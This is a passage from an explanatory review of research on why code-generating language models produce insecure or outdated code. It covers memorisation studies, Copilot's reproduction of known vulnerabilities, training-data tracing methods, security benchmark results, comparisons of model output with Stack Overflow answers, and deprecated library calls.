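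The context can change the odds considerably. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 files have a comment about SQL injection just above the query, and 40 of those 50 continue with a safe query. The best-fitting model then gives the insecure version a probability of 0.2 when the comment is present and about 0.94 when it isn't. Asking for "secure" code can help in the same way, but only to the extent that such words accompanied secure code in training. Old code in the prompt has the opposite effect. A file that begins with `import urllib2` almost certainly continues in Python 2, so the line makes other outdated calls more likely in the model's output.

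Later training can override these odds, sometimes by accident. *SoK* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on ordinary internet comments that contained no code. They had the models solve short Python problems and ran two analysers, Bandit and Pylint, on the solutions. The rate of flagged issues rose by a relative 16% after training on harmless comments and 34% after training on toxic ones, while the code worked as well as before or better. The Python problems left few opportunities for a serious vulnerability, so the increases are a poor guide to real software. But they show that the code a model writes can change even when its new training data contains no code.

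### Memorisation and habit

A model can reproduce a flaw in several ways. In verbatim memorisation, it repeats a particular training example word for word. In functional memorisation, it writes code that behaves like a particular training example but looks different. It can also learn a general pattern, such as building queries by joining strings, from many examples, and would still learn it if any one of them were removed.

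*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, measured verbatim memorisation in CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 5 million Python files. CodeParrot was weak even then, solving 3.8% of a standard set of programming problems on the first try, but its training data was public and small enough to search. The researchers generated 20,000 outputs without giving the model any instructions, then used a clone detector to find passages of at least six lines that matched the training data exactly.

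The researchers found 40,125 different passages, many of them boilerplate. In a sample of 381 passages, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements. When the researchers prompted the model with the first line of a function, which is closer to how programmers use such tools, the matches contained more working code.

Passages that appeared more often in the training data also tended to appear more often in the outputs. The rank correlation was 0.804, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Learning from frequency would produce this pattern, but the comparison covered only passages that the model had reproduced, so it can't show how many copies of a snippet are needed before a model repeats it. Yang and colleagues also had no comparison model, so some of the matches may be routine code that CodeParrot would have written anyway.

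To rule that out, researchers need a similar model that wasn't trained on the code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, mainly used versions of OLMo 3 saved before and after a late phase of its training. They chose functions from the data for that phase, up to 5,000 per dataset, and kept only those with fairly distinctive logic. They gave both versions the first line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had them write the rest of the function.

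An AI coding agent then ran the original function and both attempts on the same inputs, usually ten sets. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if the later version's attempt matched the original's results at least 80% of the time, the earlier version's attempt didn't, and the text of the later version's attempt differed substantially from the original. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model organised the code differently but matched the original's results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version matched none.

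For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the dataset. The rates were 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models. Near-verbatim memorisation, measured with the same kind of comparison, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of functions across the models. The two methods mostly found different cases. For the larger OLMo model, a text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

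These rates may somewhat overstate memorisation, because the later version had trained on much more than the chosen functions. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have become better at programming. The earlier version had also already trained on part of the data.

The study also suggests that altered copies help a model learn a function. Python functions that the larger model reproduced in behavior but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. The reproduced functions had fewer than one textual near-duplicate on average. BigCode's method of removing near-duplicates, which compares runs of tokens, would leave most such variants in a corpus. However, this part of the analysis didn't exclude functions that the earlier version could also write, so functions with many variants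 may just be easier to guess.

Neither percentage measures the influence of ordinary forum code. The functions had at least ten lines and unusual logic, whereas a typical flawed snippet is short and common. An earlier version of the model would probably also build a query by joining strings, so the test would not count that flaw as memorised, even if the model had learned it entirely from forum answers.

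Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to detect memorisation without a comparison model or access to the training data. They made small changes to a task, such as renaming variables, and measured how sharply answer quality dropped from one level of change to the next. A model should fail suddenly when the wording changes if it has memorised the task, but get worse gradually if it understands it. They tested eight open models on 19 sets of tasks.

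On CVEFixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their repairs, the largest drop was below 0.1 for every model. On the other vulnerability-detection sets, it was usually 0.4 to 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general patterns of vulnerability from CVEFixes rather than memorising it. But a model that gave nearly the same verdict every time, whether or not the code was vulnerable, would also show a drop close to zero. The researchers add that heavy duplication might let a model tolerate small changes to code it has memorised.

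High scores are also ambiguous, since a model may fail the altered task simply because it never understood the original. The paper says StarCoder's training data included two of the test sets, APPS and CodeContest, which makes its results a useful check on the method. StarCoder's score stood out on APPS, at about 0.8, but the researchers report no similar jump on CodeContest. The method can therefore miss data that a model has seen.

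### Copilot and known vulnerabilities

If a model has seen both a vulnerable file and its repaired version, it could reproduce either. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), tested this with an early version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. For each of 153 known vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, the researchers deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then asked Copilot to continue the file.

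Copilot's suggestion matched the original vulnerable code in 51 cases (33.3%) and the project's later fix in 39 (25.5%). Of these 90 matches, 66 were exact and 24 were judged close enough by programmers. The other 63 suggestions (41.2%) matched neither version, and the researchers didn't check whether they were secure.

| Year the vulnerability was published | Cases | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Neither |
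|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 51 | 31.4% | 15.7% | 52.9% |
| 2018 | 70 | 34.3% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| 2019 | 32 | 34.4% | 40.6% | 25.0% |

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. But they chose only cases in which a human had written a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100% by design, and almost any tool would have done better.

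The study is evidence of what Copilot reproduced, but it can't show why. The researchers couldn't check whether the files were in the training data, because outsiders had no access to it. They doubted that copying from the training data fully explained the matches, since GitHub had said that Copilot copied passages longer than 150 characters only about 1% of the time. That figure is weak support for their doubt, because GitHub didn't measure it by giving Copilot the beginning of published files, a method close to the standard way of drawing out memorised text.

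Copilot may also have produced many of the matches without remembering the file. Some of the vulnerabilities were missing checks, which Copilot reproduced just by moving on to the next obvious line. *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a 2025 study of code with a history of bugs, raises the same concern about buggy and corrected versions coexisting in a project's history.

### Copying a flaw from the prompt

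A flaw can also come from code in the prompt. *SoK* tested for such copying in a December 2025 experiment and found little sign of it. The experiment used 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions covering 75 types of flaw. Six models were given either the vulnerable function or its patched version, then asked to write a new one. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw.

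The researchers conclude that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from a single example, but their counts make this less certain. In 287 cases across the six models, the flaw appeared only after the model had seen the vulnerable version, and in about 187 it appeared only after the patched version. The researchers call this symmetrical, but a gap that large would be unlikely if the version made no difference. The cases aren't fully independent, though, because the models all saw the same 200 functions. The gap equals about 8% of the functions per model, which is also hard to reconcile with the reported effect of 1.0% to 5.5%.

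The design could also have hidden a real effect. The main prompt told the model to solve a different problem in a different field and not to copy the exact logic, so the original flaw may often have been irrelevant to the new function. The researchers got similar results with three other prompts, including one that asked for the exact same coding patterns. But the language model that judged the code was probably unreliable, and its errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are. In a separate test in the same paper, six language models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on a standard measure of vulnerability detection, where 1 is perfect.

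None of the prompts reproduced the most common situation, in which a programmer asks for another function in an existing file. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a coding assistant will ignore flaws in a user's own project.

### Searching an open corpus

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that can search the published training data of OLMo models within moments for the text of a response. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This sorting lets a program find a phrase without reading the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

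*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the main steps. The system splits the output into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest passage that also occurs in the corpus. It then drops any passage that lies inside a longer match and links the rest to the documents that contain them. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, the system matched several separate fragments of a short biography.

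Common phrases would dominate the results, so such systems favour distinctive matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar tool that multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the rarest passages. The tool also labels whether a document contains the whole output or only part of it. This label is useful because OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a passage it highlights may not occur as a whole anywhere in the corpus.

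Building an index of trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation, but each search after that takes little. A match proves that the text is in the corpus, but not that the model learned it from the matching document. A search for the joined SQL query would probably return a great many files.

Exact search also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by about 30 to 45 percentage points at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files shared.

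### Guessing what was in the training data

Without the corpus, researchers can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behavior whether it trained on a particular text. In a simple version, the researcher records the probability the model assigns to each token in the text and combines these into a perplexity score, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The researcher then compares this score with a baseline, such as a smaller model's score, and guesses that the text was in the training data if the score is unusually low.

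The baseline is necessary because plenty of unseen code is predictable. Almost any code model would give the joined SQL query a low perplexity score.

Yang and colleagues tried a closely related task, using perplexity to pick out CodeParrot outputs that contained memorised text. For each of their three best scores, between 79% and 100% of the 100 highest-ranked outputs contained some, but so did roughly half of all the outputs. A closer look at the results for a smaller version of CodeParrot showed that two of the scores had found only licence notices. Comparing the scores of the larger and smaller models worked better, but even then only 12% of the memorised passages contained code logic.

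Membership inference takes little computation, because it needs only one run of the model for each text and perhaps another for the baseline. But it requires the token probabilities, which a company may not reveal. Even a correct guess doesn't show whether the model was trained on a forum post or on a copy of it on GitHub, or whether the text affected a given output.

### Estimating the effect of one example

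Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, give the first half of the calculation:

```
new parameters ≈ θ − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

Here θ is the model's current parameters, z is the training example and ε is the extra weight given to it. L(z) is the model's loss on the example, and its gradient, ∇L(z), lists how quickly that loss changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table describing the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.

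Removing one of N equally weighted examples means setting ε to −1/N. To find the effect on a particular output y, the researcher multiplies the resulting movement by the gradient of the loss on that output:

```
change in L(y) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive answer means the output would become less likely without the example.

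The query example is small enough to check by hand, using a model with a single parameter that sets the odds of the insecure version. At a probability of 0.9, the gradient for an insecure example is −0.1 and H is 0.09. The estimated change in loss from removing one insecure file is therefore 0.01 / 0.09 / 1,000, or about 0.00011. Refitting the model to the remaining 999 files lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8999 and gives the same change in loss to that precision.

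For a real model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore approximate H by treating parts of the model separately and replacing each large table with smaller ones. Quinzan and colleagues cite earlier work that applied such methods to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To save computation, the earlier researchers first narrowed the candidate training examples by text similarity, which could exclude an influential example that looked different from the output.

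Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the estimates. Basu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the approximation breaks down in deep neural networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that influence functions are still useful because they approximate how a model would adjust to an example while staying close to its current predictions. This differs from the effect of training a new model without the example. Researchers can therefore use influence scores to choose which documents to investigate, but only retraining without them can confirm that they mattered.

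Quinzan and colleagues used the method to flag groups of prompts likely to produce insecure code, by measuring how strongly a model's answers would affect its parameters. They didn't trace any answer to its source.

### Tracing an output to a forum post

No published study appears to have traced a naturally occurring insecure output to a particular forum post. Yang and colleagues came closest with a CodeParrot output that puts a user's ID directly into an SQL query. They present it as memorised from the training data, which came from GitHub. They disguised the code to protect its author, so other researchers can't look for an older version on a forum. The Node.js file server has a much better documented history, but Akhoundali and colleagues couldn't search the chatbots' training data.

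To show convincingly that an insecure output came from a particular forum post, researchers would need an open model whose training corpus includes forum posts, and an output distinctive enough to identify one of them. They would then have to establish that the post came first and retrain the model without the post and its copies. Those copies can be hard to find when a corpus's records of their origins are as unreliable as those in The Stack v2.

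Searching for a single source of a common flaw may be misguided. In the query example, removing one post lowers the probability of insecure code by only 0.0001. Suppose developers had copied 300 of the 900 insecure files from one forum answer. Removing all 300 would leave 600 insecure files out of 700, and the probability would fall only to about 0.86, so with greedy decoding the model would still write the insecure query every time.

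## How often generated code is insecure, and how it compares with forum code

Chatbots got the file server wrong 95% of the time, but that figure covers one program and one kind of flaw, so it doesn't measure how often generated code is flawed in general. To measure that, researchers have to choose a set of tasks and a way of finding flaws, and either choice can change the result as much as switching models can.

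### Three ways to find a flaw

Most large studies use static analysis because it takes little effort. An analyser such as CodeQL tracks every value that enters the program from outside. If the value reaches a dangerous function, such as one that runs an SQL command, without first passing through code that makes it safe, the analyser reports it. This works less well on short functions, which make up much of the generated code in these tests, because the code doesn't show where their inputs come from. Some researchers use a simpler method that doesn't track values and only searches the code for telltale text, such as the name of a weak encryption function.

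Another method is to run the program and attack it. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the program has a flaw, but a failed one may only mean that the tester chose the wrong attack, as happened when developers tested the Node.js server in a browser that cleaned up their request. This method also requires code that runs, which rules out most fragments.

Experts can instead read the code and consider its purpose. In Verdi and colleagues' study of C++ answers, reviewers marked 498 snippets as possibly vulnerable and narrowed these to 99 after checking the context. Studies that rely on expert review tend to be small because it is slow and reviewers disagree.

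### Why a low flaw rate can mislead

Suppose two models each write 100 programs, and testers check every program for flaws and also check whether it works.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Works and has no flaw | 30 | 45 |
| Works but has a flaw | 25 | 45 |
| Has no flaw but doesn't work | 30 | 5 |
| Has a flaw and doesn't work | 15 | 5 |
| **Flaw rate** | **40%** | **50%** |
| **Secure-and-correct rate** | **30%** | **45%** |

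Model A has the lower flaw rate, but half of its flawless programs are useless, and Model B produces 50% more of the programs users want.

The secure-and-correct rate can also be misleading. Model B does better on it mainly because its programs work more often. Among the programs that work, 45% of Model A's have a security flaw (25 of 55), compared with 50% of Model B's (45 of 90). A developer who discards the programs that don't work and ships the rest without a security review would be slightly safer with Model A. Studies should therefore report both how many programs work and how many are secure and correct.

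### Flaw rates in 2026

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has tested code models repeatedly since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test, in which each model has to complete 80 functions, each with a comment explaining what the function should do. The tasks cover four types of flaw in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each combination. The prompts don't mention security. Veracode runs its own static analyser on the code. It also tracks whether the syntax is valid, but it describes no test of whether the functions work, so its pass rate doesn't measure how often the code is both secure and correct.

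The four flaw types are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so an attacker can run a script in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, an attacker uses input to forge entries in the program's log.

| Share of outputs that passed | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
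| Average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Java, all flaw types | 29% | 30% | 31% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October with 73%, one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. Veracode (2026) called 73% a record but gave the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July.

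Claude's improvement is much larger. In Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), six Claude models, the latest being Sonnet 4.5, scored between 49% and 53%. The best Claude score therefore rose by about 20 points in a year. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the rise in the overall average is harder to interpret. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may just reflect which models were tested.

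Vonk also noticed that the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but the rates for the four flaw types average 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. If Veracode still used five tasks for every combination, all three averages should be about the same. The July figures are inconsistent too. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), large models averaged 53% and medium and small ones 51%, which can't produce an overall average of 56%. The breakdowns probably include older models that the overall average leaves out.

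If the test design hasn't changed, a score of 73% weakens the conclusion that models have improved only on the easy flaws. That score is about 58 of 80 tasks, and only 40 tasks concern SQL injection and cryptography, so the model must have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. At the rates in the table, it would have passed about six. The best models therefore seem much better at avoiding the hard flaws than Veracode's breakdown suggests, though they still fail many of those tasks.

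A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov did measure both security and correctness. Its four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their solutions were both secure and correct. Fewer than half of the working programs were therefore secure, even if the 36% and 83% came from the same model. The gap between these rates and Veracode's doesn't show how many of Veracode's passing functions were broken, because the two studies used different tasks.

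The security company Checkmarx funded Kabanov's study, and both Checkmarx and Veracode benefit when customers worry about generated code. Vonk notes that Veracode's October post recommends a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but Veracode's rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of a company's code is vulnerable. Each of its tasks has a possible insecure solution, while most everyday code gives a model fewer chances to fail. Veracode also tests the models alone, without the tools, safeguards and human review that may accompany them in practice.

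### ChatGPT against forum answers in 2024

Comparing the flaw rates of model and forum code requires applying the same measure to both. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) did this in *Just another copy and paste?*, using security-related Java questions asked on the forum between 2008 and 2017. They gave each question to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked for code that would compile. They ran CodeQL on both the model's code and the forum's. CodeQL needs complete Java programs, so they excluded most of the forum code. Of 3,739 forum snippets, 216 compiled, and 108 of those had a usable counterpart from ChatGPT.

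CodeQL found 248 flaws in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in the forum's. Hamer and colleagues describe this as 20% fewer, but the difference is 18% of the forum's total. Their main test found the difference significant, but it overstates the certainty because it treated every flaw as separate evidence, and one forum snippet alone had 24. When they compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was well within what chance could produce. Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one flaw, 87 compared with 83. Some of the flaws were code-quality problems, such as comparisons that always give the same answer.

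The kinds of flaw differed more clearly. The forum's code used weak cryptography more often (122 cases, compared with 95 for ChatGPT), and in 16 cases it misused a random number generator in a way that ChatGPT's code never did. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the code 36 times, compared with 20 on the forum.

The reported overlap of 79% implies that about 75 of the 108 pairs of generated and forum snippets had a flaw on both sides. About 67 such pairs would be expected by chance, since roughly four in five snippets on each side were flawed. When Hamer and colleagues counted specific flaws, only 25% appeared in both members of a pair.

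Even those shared flaws don't necessarily come from training, because the prompt contained the full text of the forum question, including any code in it. If the asker's code has a weak encryption function, a human answerer and a chatbot may both keep it.

### The same tasks in 2026

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, July 2026) is a newer comparison of generated code and forum code. Rashidi wrote prompts for 31 common programming tasks, nearly all involving security, such as storing passwords or accepting uploaded files. Nine openly available models, including versions of Mistral and Nemotron, produced 411 programs. For the forum code, Rashidi searched Stack Overflow for each task and took the largest piece of code from answers with a positive score, which gave 117 snippets.

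The models' prompts described the task without including any forum code, so copying from the prompt can't explain the similarities. The study's weakness is that Rashidi used regular expressions, which are text patterns, to detect secure and insecure practices. Each snippet's score is the share of the task's secure patterns it contains minus the share of the task's insecure patterns it contains, so scores range from −1 to 1.

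The models averaged 0.40 and the forum 0.12. Ten of the 31 tasks had no forum answers, which could have distorted the comparison. On the 21 tasks with code from both, the models still averaged 0.38 and the forum 0.10, and the models scored higher on 16 of them.

Much of that gap comes from length, however. Rashidi asked the models for complete solutions, which averaged 50 lines, compared with 14 for the forum snippets. A forum answer gets no credit for a precaution it doesn't mention, even if the question was about something else. Of the six forum answers Rashidi found on password storage, one used a strong function and one a weak function, so at least four used neither. Those four score poorly but don't necessarily give bad advice. The insecure patterns are more informative, because a snippet has to contain something bad to match one.

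| Insecure pattern | Forum answers | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an SQL command from user input | 2 of 16 | 0 of 52 |
| Protects passwords with a weak function | 1 of 6 | 0 of 41 |
| Puts user input straight into a web page | 1 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| Lets any website read the program's data | 6 of 24 | 13 of 41 |
| Runs user input through the system's command line | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
| Fetches any web address a user supplies, with no checks | 0 of 2 | 6 of 12 |
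| Contains the secret for a login service | 0 of 20 | 29 of 80 |
| Contains the secret key that protects session cookies | 0 of 4 | 20 of 40 |

Model-generated code apparently avoids some of the forum's best-known insecure practices. None of the models' 52 database programs joined user input into an SQL command, which agrees with Veracode's high pass rates for SQL injection. All 41 password programs used a strong function, one that is deliberately slow so that an attacker can't try billions of guesses. Of the model programs that handled login tokens, the signed pieces of data that show who a user is, 88% checked whether the token had expired, compared with 30% of the forum answers.

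Forum answers and model programs share other insecure habits. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but a program can make exceptions for trusted sites. A quarter of the relevant forum answers made an exception for every site, as did nearly a third of the model programs. The forum answers did this more often only in Python, although Rashidi's text omits that qualification. Even the Python program that Rashidi prints as an example of a model's safer behaviour allows every site, with a comment that access should be restricted in production.

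The models also put secrets in their code, which Rashidi didn't find in any of the forum answers. Rashidi's explanation is that a complete program needs a value there, while a short answer can leave it out. Many of these values are obvious placeholders. One program uses "your-secret-key" as its key, next to a comment recommending a safer method for real use. If the developer doesn't replace that key, it becomes a serious flaw. The regular expressions can't distinguish a placeholder from a real secret.

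In some cases, the generated code mentions a danger but leaves out the defence. If a server fetches any address that a user supplies, an attacker can use it to reach private machines on the server's own network. One model's program for this task has a comment saying that production code should check the address to prevent the attack, but the next lines fetch the address without checking it. Even models that can write safer code produce code like this when the prompt doesn't mention security. Similarly, the chatbots in the file-server test wrote safer programs after a follow-up request.

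Individual rates in the table could be quite inaccurate, because no task has more than eight forum answers and some have only one or two. The patterns also produce false matches. Eight of the 12 Go programs for file uploads cleaned the uploaded file's name, and eight matched the pattern for using the raw name in a path, so at least four did both, and some of those are probably safe. The models tested are openly available, so the results may not hold for leading commercial ones such as the newest Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

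Rashidi also trained a classifier to tell forum code from model code. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". It relied mostly on length and structure, and less on security patterns. So these models don't write programs that look like forum answers, although part of the difference comes from asking them for complete programs.

### Repairing flawed programs

Rashidi then gave the models 21 short flawed programs and asked them to fix the security problem. A repair counted as successful if it replaced the insecure pattern with an expected secure one. By that measure, 101 of 131 repairs (77%) succeeded. The best models fixed about 90%, and the worst fixed 11 of 21 (52%).

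In 16% of the attempts, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the expected defence. Rashidi warns that such a repair can pass a scan while leaving the code insecure, for example if a model deletes a weak password function and stores the password as plain text. But some of these partial fixes may be sound repairs that use methods Rashidi's patterns don't cover. Nobody ran or attacked the repaired programs, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 77%.

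SQL injection was among the easiest flaws to repair, with 27 successes in 28 attempts. Path traversal, the flaw in the file server, was much harder, with six successes in 13. All three attempts failed to fix an open redirect, which lets an attacker send visitors from a trusted site to a malicious one.

The results only partly support Rashidi's conclusion that models are good at replacing a bad function with a standard good one and poor at adding a missing check. The models replaced a weak password function in only 13 of 21 attempts, although this is a standard substitution that Rashidi lists among the reliable repairs. They added a check to a user-supplied address in four of five attempts. With so few attempts per flaw, a general rule about which repairs are easy seems premature.

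### Pasting forum code into a chatbot

Rashidi's study had models look for a security flaw, but developers more often paste in code because something else is wrong with it. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested whether models would mention a flaw that nobody had asked about. They selected 300 Stack Overflow questions in Python and JavaScript that didn't mention security but contained code that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. They gave the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and three researchers read all 900 answers.

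In one example, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a program has reached the right server. The empty TrustManager removes the same protection from Android apps. All three models fixed the extra characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

For half of the questions, someone on the forum had pointed out the security problem in a reply. For the other half, nobody had, and Sajadi and colleagues renamed variables in the code and made other changes that didn't affect the flaw.

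| Model | Warned, when a forum reply had mentioned security | Warned, when no reply had and the code was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Sajadi and colleagues think the gap between the columns may exist because the models had seen the original questions and warnings in training. If so, the forum would be a source of good security advice as well as bad code. But the two sets also differ in that the second contained a wider variety of flaws, and the flaws that forum users noticed may be easier to notice. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to give a model the same questions in both original and rewritten form.

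The models warned about sensitive information in log files in 31% of cases but caught rarer flaws, including path traversal, once at most. When they gave a warning, they usually explained more than the forum's users had. GPT-4 gave the cause of the problem in 95% of its warnings on the first set, compared with 82% of the forum's warnings.

Sajadi and colleagues next took 50 questions for which no model had given a warning and tried two changes to the prompt with GPT-4. Adding the words "Address security vulnerabilities" produced warnings for 19 of the 25 questions from the first set but only six of the 25 from the second. Adding CodeQL's description of the flaw raised these numbers to 24 and 20, though CodeQL had then already found the flaw and GPT-4 only had to report it and suggest a fix. In four of the 50 answers, GPT-4 addressed security but did not answer the user's question.

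These models date from 2024, and newer ones may warn more often. The result still shows another way that flaws in forum code can end up in a model's output. A developer can paste in a vulnerable snippet and get it back with one bug fixed and the vulnerability intact, regardless of what the model learned in training.

### How much of this comes from the forum

Veracode attributes much of the problem to old public code, including Stack Overflow. In its Spring update, it argues that training data contains thousands of SQL queries built by joining strings and far fewer safe ones, and that models write the pattern that appears most often. It also suggests that Java scores badly because models learned from old Java code. Veracode hasn't tested either explanation, and its own results count against the one about SQL, because models wouldn't pass 82% of the SQL injection tasks if most of the queries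 in their training data were unsafe and they simply followed the majority.

Forum code might contribute to that success. In Rashidi's small sample of Python database answers, half used the safe form and a quarter joined strings. A model that learned those proportions and usually chose the most likely option would rarely write an unsafe query. The rarity of unsafe queries in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that it learned better practice elsewhere.

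Password storage and token expiry are better evidence of other influences, because the models nearly always do what only a minority of the sampled forum answers did. Rashidi suggests the models picked up newer guidance while the highly voted answers stayed old. Newer repositories, official documentation or fine-tuning could be responsible. Comparing recent forum answers with old ones would show whether the forum has caught up.

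The hard-coded secrets in the models' code are weak evidence about whether the models learned this habit from the forum. Hamer and colleagues, who compared compilable programs, found passwords and keys in forum code too, but Rashidi's forum answers contained none, which seems to suggest that the models didn't learn the habit there. Any collection of complete example programs, on the forum or elsewhere, could have taught models to fill in a placeholder.

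Changes over time give a stronger reason to look for causes other than forum code. Claude's best score on Veracode's test rose by about 20 points in a year, while Stack Overflow's archive barely changed, so the archive can't explain the rise. Anthropic, which makes Claude, must have changed something else, whether the mix of training data, the fine-tuning or how long the model reasons before it answers. Veracode's scores can't show which of these mattered, or how much of the remaining failure rate comes from forum code, because none of these comparisons varied the training data.

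## Deprecated functions and old library versions in generated code

Code with none of the flaws Veracode tested for can still fail on a current installation because a library it uses has changed since the model was trained. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has twice replaced its function for least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to data. In August 2019, its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` and recommended `torch.lstsq`. That recommendation became outdated less than two years later, in June 2021, when they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

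The old function has also had more time to accumulate in any collection of code. Suppose programmers publish 1,000 files a year that need a certain function, and its maintainers rename it after ten years. Even if everyone switches to the new name immediately, two years later there will be 10,000 files with the old name and 2,000 with the new one. If a model were trained on those files, 83% of them would contain the old name, and the new name would need eight more years to catch up. Programmers could close the gap sooner by updating their old files, but many don't. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls.

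A model's training data also ends at a cutoff date. If maintainers deprecate a function after that date, the function appears in the data only as current code. Information about the change can reach the model only through later training or the prompt.

### Deprecated, removed and insecure functions

A deprecated function may keep working for years. PyTorch's documentation advises against `torch.norm`, which measures the size of a vector, but programs that call it still run. By contrast, Python's maintainers removed the `distutils` module in version 3.12, so older packages that need it during installation fail to install. A function can also be insecure without being deprecated. Python's `pickle.loads`, which restores saved data, will run any code an attacker has hidden in that data. The maintainers warn about this but haven't deprecated the function.

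The time between a deprecation notice and a broken program varies a lot. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) tracked 830 deprecated functions, classes and methods in 33 libraries by running an old call to each one on successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still worked after the notice. In the rest, it had stopped working by the release that announced the deprecation, so users who upgraded had no warning period.

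Checking whether a function is still defined in a library's source code can also give the wrong answer about whether it still works. The only sure test is to run the call on the version in question. SciPy's developers removed one function's original definition in version 1.8.0 but kept the old name working by redirecting it. In Gensim, a library for analysing text, an old call stopped working in version 1.0.0, although the definition stayed in the source code until 4.0.0.

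### How often models chose the deprecated function

Wang and colleagues made the best-known measurement of deprecated calls in generated code. They read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries (NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers) for versions released since January 2019. When the maintainers named a replacement for a deprecated function, the researchers recorded the two as a pair. They then searched public repositories for code that used these functions and kept the 145 pairs for which they found uses of each function.

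The search produced 9,022 pieces of code with a deprecated call and 19,103 with a replacement. The researchers cut each one off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. They measured the deprecated-use rate:

```
deprecated-use rate = deprecated calls / (deprecated calls + replacement calls)
```

The published percentages imply that GPT-3.5 made about 1,389 calls to deprecated functions and 2,321 to their replacements, so 37.4% of these calls were deprecated. This rate excludes completions that called neither function. GPT-3.5 called one of the two in only 13.2% of its completions, and no model did so in more than 23.4%.

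| Model | After outdated code | After up-to-date code | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
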